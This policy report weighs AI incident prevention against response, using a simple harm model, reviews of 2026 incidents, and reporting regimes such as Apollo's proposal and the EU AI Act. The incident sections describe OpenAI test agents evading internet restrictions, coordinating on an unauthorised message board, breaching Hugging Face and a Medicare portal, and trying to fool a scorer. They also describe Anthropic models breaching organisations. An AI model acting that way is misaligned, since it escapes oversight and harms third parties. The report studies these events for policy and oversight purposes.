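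A similar US bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar combines a permanent ban on superintelligence with a temporary pause on advanced AI until federal rules are in place. According to the *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary* from Sanders' office, the bill would also create a new agency in case these measures fail. The agency would remove dangerous capabilities from models, such as the ability to subvert shutdown commands, and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence.

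Miotti's claim that slowing down would do nothing to reduce the threat of extinction seems too strong. He wants governments to negotiate a worldwide ban, and slower development would give negotiators the time they need. The real disagreement is about whether more time would let researchers learn to control superintelligence. Amodei thinks it would, but thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei gives no reason for believing this and does not explain how Anthropic would recognise that it was wrong.

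Other critics accept the aim of slowing down but think Amodei's limits are too weak. Andrew Yoon of the AI safety non-profit CivAI says nothing in the proposal would stop progress from accelerating dramatically, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. Anthropic's own first steps are smaller than the limits Amodei proposes. The company plans to try a 14-day waiting period, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), which is less than a quarter of the legal minimum he wants. It has also postponed the initial training of its next frontier model by at least six weeks to improve alignment and protect the model's weights. That delay is a real sacrifice for a company in a race, but it is much shorter than an extra year or two.

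### Could better response encourage more risk?

Economists call it "moral hazard" when insured people take less care because somebody else will bear part of the loss. Response capacity might have a similar effect on AI companies. If the government can contain incidents quickly, a company can expect releasing a model to do less harm, and may release one it would otherwise have held back. Ministers might likewise decide that, with a good crisis team, they can do without a strict licensing law.

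Under ControlAI's draft bill, a court deciding whether a developer was reckless would have to consider any extra precautions the developer took, but not those meant to manage the risks of a superintelligence rather than prevent its development. A developer therefore could not defend itself by pointing to an excellent emergency plan.

Some evidence suggests that companies prefer government powers that apply late. According to Common Dreams, Charlie Bullock of LawAI says the only federal bill Anthropic has supported was an industry draft that would have restricted the government's power to block dangerous models unless they posed imminent catastrophic harm. A power that applies only when disaster is imminent is closer to emergency response than to prevention. But Bullock is a critic of the company, and Amodei's later proposals would allow governments to block models much earlier. Anthropic's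 weakening of its pledge is also consistent with this preference, although the company attributed the change to competition rather than to confidence in anyone's ability to respond.

Taking more risk is not always a mistake. Better brakes let people drive faster and may still make them safer overall. Moral hazard is a problem if the company taking the risk does not pay for the harm, or if people believe the response is better than it is.

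Liability law can help with the first problem, because a company that expects to pay for an incident has less reason to relax its precautions when the government is ready for one. Amodei wants AI companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they have complied with every safety rule, though he argues that liability alone would not be enough. Liability works poorly for a catastrophe, since no company could pay for millions of deaths, and after an extinction there would be nobody to compensate.

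Overconfidence is harder to deal with. Mengesha would address it by building regular review into the proposed registry of response plans. Realistic exercises should help, because an exercise that goes badly shows ministers what the government cannot do.

Prevention can also create false confidence. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that regulators do not know how to judge a model's future dangers reliably, so approving models case by case could let companies "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval", according to Common Dreams. A minister who trusts a safety certificate too much may take the same risks as one who trusts a crisis team too much. The moral-hazard argument is a reason to test both kinds of measure, and to set the standard for releasing a model without regard to how well the government could deal with the consequences.

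### Limited money and attention

Governments have few people who understand frontier AI well. The AISI staff who test models are probably the people a lead department would call during a crisis, so each exercise that involves them delays some testing. Ministers also have limited time, and Parliament can pass only a few major bills a year.

Preparedness also has continuing costs. Mengesha notes that monitoring needs steady funding, disciplined data collection and specialist analysts, without which it declines into occasional checks that give no early warning. If officials set the triggers for action too low, false alarms make people stop trusting the system and demand looser standards, but if the triggers are too high, harm builds up unnoticed.

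However, prevention and preparedness compete most for the few specialists who could do either job. Most of the people who would keep hospitals running or restore a power grid are not AI experts and could not switch to model testing. Anthropic has a similar problem, though it is far richer than any government AI unit. According to InfoCom, it has moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and plans to move more than 100 others.

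If response is neglected, the first specialists to work on it may achieve more than a few additional testers would. A simple model makes it easier to compare what each kind of effort achieves.

### A simple model of the choice

The model below is an illustration, and all its numbers are invented. It has five quantities:

- *n* is the number of hazardous events a year that would cause harm if nobody prevented them.
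- *p* is the share of these that prevention stops.
- *r* is the chance that responders contain one of the remaining events in time.
- *c* is the harm from an event that they contain.
- *u* is the harm from an event that they do not contain.

The number of events that get through is *n*(1 − *p*). Each of them causes *c* with probability *r* and *u* with probability 1 − *r*. The expected harm in a year is therefore:

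*n*(1 − *p*)[*rc* + (1 − *r*)*u*]

Suppose there are 10 hazardous events a year, prevention stops 90% of them, and responders have a 30% chance of containing the one that gets through. If a contained event causes 10 units of harm and an uncontained one causes 100, the expected harm is 1 × (0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 100), or 73 units a year.

If better prevention stops 95% of events, the expected harm falls to 36.5. If better response raises the chance of containment to 60%, it falls to 46. Doing both brings it down to 23.

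Improving prevention avoids 36.5 units of harm on its own and improving response avoids 27, but together they avoid only 50, because each leaves less harm for the other to reduce. Once prevention stops 95% of events, the same improvement in response avoids 13.5 units instead of 27, though that is still about 37% of the remaining harm. A government that is good at prevention therefore has less reason to spend on response, because there is less harm left to reduce.

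Expected harm is *n*(1 − *p*)[*u* − *r*(*u* − *c*)]. Raising *p* by a small amount Δ*p* reduces it by *n*[*u* − *r*(*u* − *c*)]Δ*p*, and raising *r* by Δ*r* reduces it by *n*(1 − *p*)(*u* − *c*)Δ*r*. At the starting point, one more percentage point of prevention reduces expected harm by 7.3 units, and one more percentage point of containment reduces it by 0.9.

In this model, a further percentage point of prevention is worth 7.3 units whether prevention already stops half of all events or 95% of them. Mengesha argues that, because some failures are inevitable, extra effort may achieve more in response. In the model, that conclusion also requires each further point of prevention to take much more effort than a point of containment. This is plausible if developers have already made the easy improvements, but it is an empirical claim.

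Suppose a government has enough money to raise containment from 30% to 60%, which saves 27 units. It should spend the money on prevention instead if that would raise *p* from 90% to more than about 93.7%. If the money would raise *p* only to 92%, the government should spend it on response.

The speed argument also applies to spending. If most incidents are over in minutes, no realistic budget for officials and exercises will double the chance of containment, and the money is better spent on prevention or automatic defences.

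The model accounts for irreversibility through *c* and *u*. The value of response depends on the difference between them, so response is worth nothing if a contained event does as much harm as an uncontained one. This is Miotti's view of superintelligence. But it would be a mistake to use one value of *u* − *c* for every kind of event. Suppose that 1 in 100 of the events that get through prevention causes 10,000 units of harm whatever responders do, and the rest are as before.

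| | Expected harm if responders can contain any event | Expected harm if 1 in 100 is beyond containment |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 73 | 172 |
| Prevention raised to 95% | 36.5 | 86 |
| Containment raised to 60% | 46 | 146 |
| Both | 23 | 73 |

The rare disasters more than double the value of better prevention, from 36.5 units to 86. The value of better response hardly changes, because there are still 99 ordinary events for every disaster. With one event a year getting through, the chance of at least one disaster in ten years is about 10%, roughly the level that Hubinger fears. Better prevention would halve that chance, and better response would not change it.

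If the disaster were extinction and we counted the loss as large enough, it would outweigh everything else in the calculation. This is why Mengesha can concede that prevention comes first for existential risk and still recommend more work on response.

Slowing development reduces *n*, the number of hazardous events a year. Halving *n* would cut the original 73 units to 36.5, the same reduction as raising prevention to 95%. But a slowdown may only postpone the events. Its lasting value depends on whether people use the time to improve prevention or response, and Amodei says that pacing must not be "an empty exercise".

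### What the model leaves out

The model treats *n*, *p* and *r* as independent, but they affect each other. Investigating an incident is part of the response, and it can show developers how to prevent the next one. If the improvement in response also produced better incident reports, and these raised prevention from 90% to 92%, the expected harm would fall to 36.8. That is almost the same as if the government had spent the money raising prevention to 95%. For this to happen, companies have to report incidents and act on what others report. ControlAI's draft would encourage reporting by reducing liability for people who disclose accidents and protecting whistleblowers.

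Moral hazard works in the other direction. If better response made developers careless and prevention fell from 90% to about 84%, the whole benefit of raising containment to 60% would disappear. The same would happen if companies released more risky models and hazardous events rose from 10 a year to about 16. We do not know how large either effect would be for AI, so a government that invests in response should watch whether companies' safeguards weaken afterwards.

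The model also averages over good and bad years. A government might reasonably pay more to avoid a single disaster of 10,000 units of harm than to avoid 100 incidents of 100 units each, because a society can recover between small incidents. That would be another reason to put prevention first for the worst events. Some measures also affect more than one quantity in the model. Under ControlAI's draft, the Home Secretary could order a developer to stop work when an AI model's abilities approached a dangerous level, even if the developer had broken no law. Such an order would be prevention if it came early enough and containment if it came after the AI model had escaped.

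## What did the AI incidents of 2026 show about detection and response?

The choice between prevention and response depends partly on how soon somebody notices that prevention has failed, and how much a quick response can then change. Four episodes in 2026 give some evidence on both. In three, AI agents got into other organisations' computer systems. In the fourth, researchers used AI models to find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language behind much of the web, and governments took some of their websites offline as a precaution.

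### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws by itself. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI had left out some of the safeguards it uses in its products. Most of the trouble came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, though GPT-5.6 Sol, a model on sale, was also involved.

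*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Two of the three investigators work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and the third for Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

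Most of the dates below come from the technical report OpenAI published on 26 August. The date Hugging Face cut off the agents comes from the blogger Dubach.

| Date (2026) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During a training run, an agent leaves the first message asking other agents for help |
| 26 May | Agents get internet access against OpenAI's rules; at about this time, an internal team notices some of the activity |
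| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; on-call staff trace it to ExploitGym and advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders find that agents have taken control of an internal service; OpenAI takes it offline and repairs it |
| 7 July | OpenAI restarts its cybersecurity tests |
| 8 July | Agents regain internet access and set up a new message board |
| 11 July | Agents run their first commands on Hugging Face's servers |
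| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts off the agents' access |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack, which it has reported to law enforcement, without knowing who was behind it |
| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to start stopping the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI makes its role public |

Hugging Face noticed the attack within about two days, even though it began on a weekend. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), an AI system that sorts security alerts detected it. The company then used AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, a job that would usually take days. It has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

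Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but their preventive safeguards blocked its requests, which contained real attack commands. It switched to an open-weight model on its own computers, and now advises other companies to have such a model ready before an incident. This preparation is inexpensive, and its usefulness here complicates the case against open-weight models.

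Hugging Face's response may not be what ended the attack. Wijk and colleagues found that many of the agents' runs stopped early on 12 July, for reasons they could not establish, and that activity then declined. Some of the agents may have run out of time.

OpenAI found out about its own role in the attack partly by luck. On 17 July, it asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later, it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after the attack (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*).

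### Could OpenAI have stopped it earlier?

OpenAI had noticed warning signs in late May, on 27 June and on 5 July, so the main failure was in deciding what the signs meant and who needed to know. The people in charge of the response on 5 July did not know about the message board or understand its significance, although another team had seen some of it six weeks earlier. The tests restarted on 7 July, four days before the attack on Hugging Face.

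This supports Mengesha's argument for agreeing in advance what should trigger a response. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company now expects staff who receive its most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Under that rule, the on-call staff would probably have had to pause the test on 27 June if the alert had been rated that severe, because the activity they found was real.

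Better prevention could have worked too. The test's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Removing impossible tasks, or training agents to stop when they meet one, would have removed much of the motive for cheating. OpenAI also found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for probing systems they were not meant to touch.

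OpenAI says that its current monitoring, which searches a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but the claim benefits from hindsight, because OpenAI improved its monitors after studying this incident. OpenAI already had such monitors before July but did not run them on this test.

The speed of the attack gives some support to doubts that officials can respond in time. On Hugging Face's systems, the agents took under 13 hours to go from controlling a single program to having administrator-level access across several groups of servers. At OpenAI, the alert on 19 July came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. In between, agents read 956 stored secrets from OpenAI's own systems and created an administrator account. A trained on-call team can act within a few hours,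 but a government committee would struggle to. OpenAI wants severe alerts to eventually trigger automatic shutdowns.

A duty to notify that covered only known breaches of other companies' systems would have made little difference to Hugging Face, because OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it made the connection. A wider duty, covering near misses and internal incidents, would have applied on 5 July. A regulator might then have questioned the decision to restart, but it would have had only two days to do so.

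Government powers to shut down a model would have been useless from 11 to 13 July, because nobody, including OpenAI, knew whose agents were responsible. Once OpenAI realised the agents were its own, it voluntarily shut down the research models, but it did not find and stop the last stray version until 29 July. A government that had ordered a shutdown would therefore still have depended on OpenAI to find every copy.

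Powers to investigate could matter more. Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena in August, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, Schneier (2026) asks why prosecutors have not charged OpenAI under the main US law against hacking, and says the same attack by a Chinese company's model would have caused an international crisis. Charges could make companies more careful but also slower to admit responsibility.

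### The Australian Medicare portal

OpenAI's agents also hacked Australian and US government sites, according to LBC's *'The most severe flaw in software history'*. One of the Australian cases involved the portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The main dates are:

- **18 June:** An OpenAI agent gains access to the portal.
- **August:** OpenAI becomes aware of it.
- **10 September:** The Australian government learns of it, 84 days after the access.

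At least 44 of the 84 days passed before OpenAI knew, and at least 10 passed afterwards. How the other 30 divide between the two periods depends on when in August OpenAI found out. If the law had required OpenAI to tell the government within three days, the government would have heard between 7 and 37 days sooner, but would still have been unaware for at least 47 days.

Faster detection would therefore have helped more than a duty to notify, though the duty would still have given the government more time to check the portal's records and find out whether anybody's information was at risk.

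The portal's operator could also have detected the access. Australia has little authority over tests that a Californian company runs in its own data centres, but it can monitor its own systems, close a portal and investigate. Hugging Face noticed its intruders in two days without help from OpenAI. But a quieter intrusion would be harder to spot, and the dates do not show how much the agent did inside the portal.

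The case for prevention is also strong. The Medicare agent's access came after 26 May, when agents first got round OpenAI's internet restrictions, and before the repairs of 5 July. This timing suggests but does not prove that the agent used the same weakness. If it did, OpenAI could have prevented the incident by acting on what its staff saw in late May.

### Anthropic's review of its own tests

On 30 July, nine days after OpenAI admitted its role in the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic published a review of its own testing. Three of its models had breached three real organisations during wrongly configured tests. The earliest breaches dated from April, between 91 and 120 days before the review was published. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that a harmful software package made by one of the models ran on 15 systems.

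Ordinary prevention would probably have been enough, because the tests should not have been able to reach real organisations. A second person checking the network settings might have caught the mistake. Faster detection would also have helped. Anthropic found the breaches months later, so it must have kept at least some of the evidence, and an earlier search might have found the first breaches before the later ones happened.

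A duty to notify has no effect until the developer discovers the breach, so a duty to look for breaches would be more useful, particularly after another company has reported a similar failure. Similarly, when aviation regulators find a dangerous fault in one aircraft, they can order airlines to inspect every other aircraft of the same type. An AI regulator with this power could have ordered checks across the industry in late July.

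Some companies may look for incidents without being ordered to. Axios reports that both Anthropic and Meta disclosed hacking by their models in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack. It is hard to know how many companies looked and found nothing, or did not look. A single search may also miss incidents. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September, according to Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026).

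### The PHP website shutdowns

The PHP case is different because no AI system misbehaved. The flaws had been in PHP for years and could let an attacker take over a web server without a password. PHP runs about 70% of websites whose programming language is known, so there were many possible targets.

| Date (2026) | What happened |
|---|---|
| August | The security firm Calif finds the flaws with GPT-5.6 Sol, during a check of PHP's code that OpenAI paid for |
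| August to October | PHP's developers privately prepare a fix, with help from OpenAI and security companies |
| 12–18 October | OpenAI briefs the NCSC |
| 20 October | Details leak online |
| 21 October | PHP's developers release the fix early; governments start taking websites offline |
| 22 October | 32 UK government services are offline and four are partly unavailable |

The leak was at least partly an accident. Hindustan Times' *AI-powered hackers exploit PHP flaw as Europe takes government websites offline* reports that Calif published a video demonstrating an attack and then removed it, and that the developers brought the fix forward from Thursday to Wednesday. The Korea Times' *Websites go dark worldwide as AI exposes critical security flaws* (2026) gives Wednesday as the planned date. Either way, the developers released the fix within about a day of the leak because they had already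 prepared it.

Attackers were nearly as quick. LBC's *'Millions' of exploitation attempts as 'critical' flaw sees websites taken offline* (2026) reports that the internet company Cloudflare saw thousands of attempts to use the flaws in the 10 hours before the announcement, hundreds of thousands within two hours of it, and eventually millions. Amazon's cloud business saw attempts days before the announcement, so some attackers may have known about the flaws before the leak.

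The NCSC's advice was simple enough to follow quickly. It told organisations to find their PHP systems, starting with those connected to the internet, and install the fix. Those that could not were told to use a temporary protection, or to consider going offline if that would take too long, according to Xinhua's *32 British gov't services offline amid PHP security threat* (2026). The homepages of two councils and the Office for Budget Responsibility, which publishes the UK's official economic forecasts, were back online by early the next afternoon.

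The UK benefited from advance notice, which the NCSC used to help security companies prepare protections for their customers. A minister told the House of Lords that the government had acted before the flaws became public. Downing Street said no large public-facing critical services were affected, according to LBC's *Thirty-two Government services offline amid PHP cybersecurity issue*. This is fairly good evidence for the value of preparedness. The government had a warning, technical experts and a plain instruction to give, and most of the disruption came from its own precautions.

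Earlier notice might have let officials update more websites before the leak, but every extra person who knows about an unfixed flaw makes a leak more likely. This trade-off applies differently to the Medicare case, where the access had already happened and the victim needed to know, so a good reporting rule would distinguish between the two situations.

Extra powers would probably have changed little in the UK, since public bodies could take down their own websites and most companies have a strong reason to protect theirs. France's cybersecurity agency asked local governments to take their sites offline. A power to force compliance might matter if a hospital supplier or energy company ignored the advice.

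It is hard to tell whether all the shutdowns were necessary. Not every attempted attack succeeds, and SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* suggests that mass attacks did not happen. That could be because the flaws were difficult to exploit, website owners updated quickly, or the most exposed sites were offline. Taking a council website offline for a few hours was worthwhile if there was even a modest chance of somebody taking it over.

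The case also makes it harder to argue that governments should simply restrict models with strong hacking skills, because GPT-5.6 Sol both took part in the attack on Hugging Face and found the PHP flaws. According to KSL's *Some websites go dark as operators address an AI-detected flaw*, OpenAI says that AI seems to have found the flaws before any attackers did, and it expects many more discoveries like this. Each one could require another hurried round of updates, so governments will need enough staff to respond regularly.

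### How long did each step take?

The table separates how long it took to notice each incident from how long it took to tell someone who could act. For PHP, timing starts when Calif found the flaws, because there was no break-in to detect.

| Case | Start | Time until the developer knew | Time from knowing to telling | Who was told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11 July | 9 days (Hugging Face itself noticed in about 2) | Same day | Hugging Face |
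| Medicare portal | 18 June | 44–74 days | 10–40 days | Australian government |
| Anthropic's tests | April | No more than 91–120 days, including the time before publication | Included in the previous figure | The public |
| PHP flaws | Mid-August | Not applicable | About two months, deliberately | NCSC |

In the Hugging Face and Medicare cases, most of the delay came before the developer understood what its agents had done. Rules that require companies to report what they know would directly shorten only the delay after that point. They could also shorten the earlier delay indirectly, because a company that has to explain itself to a regulator has more reason to keep good records and look for problems.

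None of the delays involved a government that knew an AI system was out of control but lacked the power to stop it, so the cases are weak evidence on whether governments need emergency powers. They are better evidence of the need for monitoring, quick decisions inside companies, and a reliable way to warn the people affected.

### How much can four cases tell us?

Four cases are too few to estimate how often responders succeed. They are also unlikely to be typical, because we know only about incidents that somebody noticed and disclosed. Counting breaches that nobody has found yet would make the average detection delay longer. A company with weak monitoring may also look safer than one that searches carefully and publishes the results.

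Most of the evidence also comes from the companies involved. The investigation by Wijk and colleagues is the best independent check, but they spent only six days at OpenAI and looked mostly at 7–13 July. OpenAI's own investigation and its plans to prevent a repeat were outside their scope, so they did not check its account of the missed warnings. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, though they say the report discloses any removal that was important to their conclusions. They also had to rely on AI agents, which they call "often-unreliable", to read most of the material.

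Even this limited check produced a different explanation of the attack. OpenAI's technical report attributes the attack mainly to a search for the test answers. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mostly wanted to learn how the test was scored so they could fool the scorer. The difference matters for prevention, because hiding the answers would not stop agents that are trying to deceive the scorer.

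METR has since called for independent investigations into the causes of incidents like this one. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months but thinks a narrower one could establish the basic facts sooner.

The known harm was limited, too. The only customer content the agents opened at Hugging Face was five datasets that seem to relate to the tests they were taking, according to extracts from Hugging Face's investigation that Schneier published. The agents were trying to score well on those tests. An attacker who wanted to destroy data or demand a ransom could have done far more damage in the two days before Hugging Face cut off access. The same response may not be adequate against somebody trying to cause harm, or against a more capable model.

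In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators shares Sobel's worry that there may not be many more warning shots. If so, people who put prevention first can reasonably argue that the 2026 cases show how easily controls fail, and that the mild results were partly luck.

### Did pausing AI development help?

The developers also paused some of their own work. A pause can contain an incident if it shuts down the model responsible. It can also give staff time to fix what failed, which helps with recovery and can prevent another incident if the repairs work.

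| When (2026) | Company | What it paused | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | OpenAI | All work with the research model behind the Hugging Face attack, and models derived from it | Restarts decided case by case |
| August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, for its latest models intended for release | Two weeks, but until 28 August for its largest planned run |
| August | Anthropic | Outside cybersecurity tests and some higher-risk training | Several weeks for the training |
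| September | OpenAI | Other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools | Until it is confident in additional safeguards |
| November | Anthropic | Initial training of its next frontier model | At least six weeks |

OpenAI says it used the August pause to strengthen the security of its research systems and move staff to safety work, and that this significantly set back its research. It restarted its largest planned run on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic described its August measures in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

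The August pause did not prevent another incident. On 20 September, an agent in an OpenAI training run got past an internet restriction and contacted an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI stopped the run, and by 25 September it had published an account and announced a much wider pause. It acted much faster than it had earlier in the year, when eight weeks passed between its staff first noticing something odd in May and its discovery in July that its agents had attacked Hugging Face.

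The Associated Press instead linked the September pause to the agents that had probed US government sites over the summer. Both may have contributed. Later that month, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests caught the model failing to stay reliably within its permitted limits, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

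These pauses are some evidence that a company can choose to stop despite competition. However, they were mostly short, and each company decided what to pause and when its safeguards were good enough to continue. A company under more commercial pressure, or one that had not just been publicly embarrassed, might not have paused. Anthropic's delay in November is the most encouraging, because it came before training began.

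## How would a government learn of an AI incident and judge how serious it is?

The Australian government learned 84 days after the fact that an OpenAI agent had got into its Medicare portal. For a government to find out sooner, somebody has to detect the incident and somebody has to report it to officials. A fast report achieves little unless officials can then judge how serious the incident is and who should deal with it, a step that emergency workers call triage.

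### Who notices first?

The people who can see an AI incident begin often cannot see the harm it causes, a problem that Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) call "detection asymmetry" in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*. A developer might see its model helping a user with a chemical weapon, but not what the user does next. A hospital treating the victims would have no reason to suspect that an AI model was involved. Developers therefore hold most of the early evidence, but have the least incentive to report it. Gomez and colleagues see this as an argument for compulsory reporting.

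Developers cannot detect every incident, though. Anthropic detected and disrupted a campaign in which hackers linked to China used its Claude model to speed up espionage against critical infrastructure in several countries. But it was intelligence analysts, journalists and media auditors who identified a set of influence campaigns funded by the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. Gomez and colleagues conclude that even perfect data sharing between AI developers would not have revealed that pattern.

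A government needs reports from victims, cloud companies, researchers and its own intelligence agencies as well as from developers. In the UK, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience proposed an AI incident reporting system in 2024, and the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill includes duties to report cyber incidents.

### Apollo Research's proposal

Developers also need to know which events to report. The OECD's test for a serious hazard, whether an event could plausibly lead to serious harm, is hard to apply quickly. Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, imagines a developer that discovers its system will strengthen an attack on a water treatment plant's computers. If nobody on duty knows much about water systems, the staff may be unable to judge whether the attack could plausibly threaten national security.

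Ortega wrote the proposal at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour. Under the proposal, the United States would make developers do most of this thinking in advance. Before releasing a frontier model to the public, a developer would write a "national security case", a structured argument, with evidence for each claim, that the model does not pose an unacceptable threat. For example, the developer might claim that the model cannot help a technically skilled person with no security training to find and exploit software flaws, and support this with a trial in which people did no better with the model than without it.

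A reportable incident is then any event that weakens a claim in the developer's safety case. For example, if a criminal uses the model for guidance on attacking an electricity substation, the incident is reportable because the developer claimed this could not happen. The developer does not have to debate what might plausibly follow.

The developer must notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering the incident, by calling an emergency line or sending a short form. The notice describes the incident, its effects, and the developer's response so far. If the incident could still get worse, the agency coordinates containment with other agencies and companies. Afterwards it can investigate the cause, with access to the model and the developer's records, and require every relevant developer to fix the same weakness.

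Ortega borrows these rules from US nuclear power, aviation and research on dangerous organisms, where the worst accidents could kill thousands of people within months. Nuclear plants must report incidents within 1 to 24 hours, depending on severity. Laboratories have 24 hours to report an escaped organism, and airlines must report an accident immediately. Regulators in these sectors also change their rules after serious incidents. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the nuclear regulator placed at least two inspectors at every plant, and after the attacks of 11 September 2001, regulators required airlines to fit stronger cockpit doors.

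These are good precedents for a short deadline, because a first notice takes little effort to send. They are less helpful for deciding what counts as an incident. A nuclear operator has to report when particular equipment, such as the emergency core cooling system, switches on. An AI model has no comparable list of parts that could trigger a report, so Ortega uses the national security case instead.

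### How the proposal would handle a cyber incident

Ortega works through an invented attack on an electricity grid.

| When | What happens |
|---|---|
| Before release | The developer claims that the model could help with a cyberattack, but that its safeguards resist jailbreaks (inputs designed to get round them) |
| Discovery | The developer finds that somebody has used the model to write convincing fake messages to grid employees, presumably to take down the grid |
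| 6 hours later | Having checked its case and seen that a claim no longer holds, the developer blocks the attacker and calls the agency's emergency line |
| After the call | The agency warns the grid operator, checks that the attack has not happened yet, and passes the attacker's details to law enforcement |
| 20 days after the report | The agency starts to investigate, and finds a new jailbreak that got past the program screening the model's inputs and outputs |
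| After the investigation | The agency makes developers add this kind of attack to their national security cases, and test new models against similar jailbreaks |

Although its case did not mention fake messages, the developer had to report the attack because it had made a broader claim about its safeguards. This is the proposal's most attractive feature, since nobody can list every possible misuse in advance.

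But the developer in this story finds out before the attackers act. The 24-hour clock starts only when the developer discovers the incident, so it would not have helped in the weeks before OpenAI knew about the Medicare access. Ortega leaves open how hard developers should have to look for incidents.

The proposal also covers only models that the public can use, which would have left out the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. Ortega accepts that companies could write cases for models they use internally, and that extension looks essential after the incidents of 2026.

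The central definition also has a problem in that a developer that makes fewer claims has fewer incidents to report. Ortega proposes that the agency review each case before release and insist on broad claims, such as that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. Another problem is that the proposal sets no standard for how much evidence "weakens" a claim. If a developer claims that its safeguards resist jailbreaks, every successful jailbreak posted online arguably weakens the claim, so the agency would have to set a threshold or receive many trivial reports.

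### Reporting dangerous abilities before any harm

Governments could also ask for reports of dangerous AI abilities before anyone misuses them. Anyone who discovers that a model can do something dangerous, such as its developer, a hired tester or an independent researcher, would tell a coordinating office in government. The office would check the report and pass it to the agencies and companies best able to defend against the danger.

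The idea comes from cybersecurity, where researchers who find a flaw usually tell the software's maker privately so that it can release a fix before attackers learn of the flaw. An AI developer might discover halfway through training that its model can break into the control systems of power stations. The developer would tighten security around the model, and power companies could use the same model to find and repair weaknesses in their own systems. If a hostile state trained a similar model a year later, it would find fewer weaknesses to exploit.

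OpenAI's advance briefing of the NCSC about the PHP flaws was close to this. The leak that followed showed that this approach is fragile, because early warning helps only while attackers do not know about the danger or cannot get the tool.

| | Apollo's incident regime | Early reporting of abilities |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers a report | An event weakens a claim in the national security case | A test or a researcher reveals a dangerous ability |
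| Earliest possible report | After public release | During training |
| The agency's first task | Find out whether the incident needs containment | Check the finding and warn those who can defend against it |
| What it can miss | Misuse that the developer has not noticed, and models in internal use | Accidents that involve abilities everyone knew about |

Neither capability reports nor incident reports would be enough alone. The government would have learned little about the wrongly configured tests behind Anthropic's breaches from a report that the company's models were good at hacking. An incident reporting regime would have done nothing about the PHP flaws until somebody exploited them.

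### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act contains two duties to report serious incidents. Article 73 requires providers of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in recruitment or in running critical infrastructure, to report to a national regulator. According to AI CERTs, a certification company, the European Commission's draft guidance sets deadlines of 2 days for widespread infringements or incidents affecting critical infrastructure, 10 days for deaths and 15 days for other serious outcomes. The other duty requires developers of the largest general-purpose models to report to the EU's AI Office without undue delay.

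Sources give different dates for Article 73 because the EU amended the Act in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus. FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) shows that the Act's general start date is still 2 August 2026. Article 73 is not among the amended exceptions listed in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, so it has formally applied since that date.

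In practice, companies will probably not have to report incidents under Article 73 until December 2027. The article covers only high-risk systems, and the Omnibus postponed the rules for classifying a system as high-risk. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), those rules start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and critical infrastructure, and on 2 August 2028 for products such as medical devices. The Commission's draft guidance is also aimed at providers and deployers of high-risk systems, according to A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents*.

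The delay matters less for frontier AI, because National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the reporting duties for general-purpose models are still on schedule. According to Legal 500, the Commission has been able to fine the developers of these models since August 2026.

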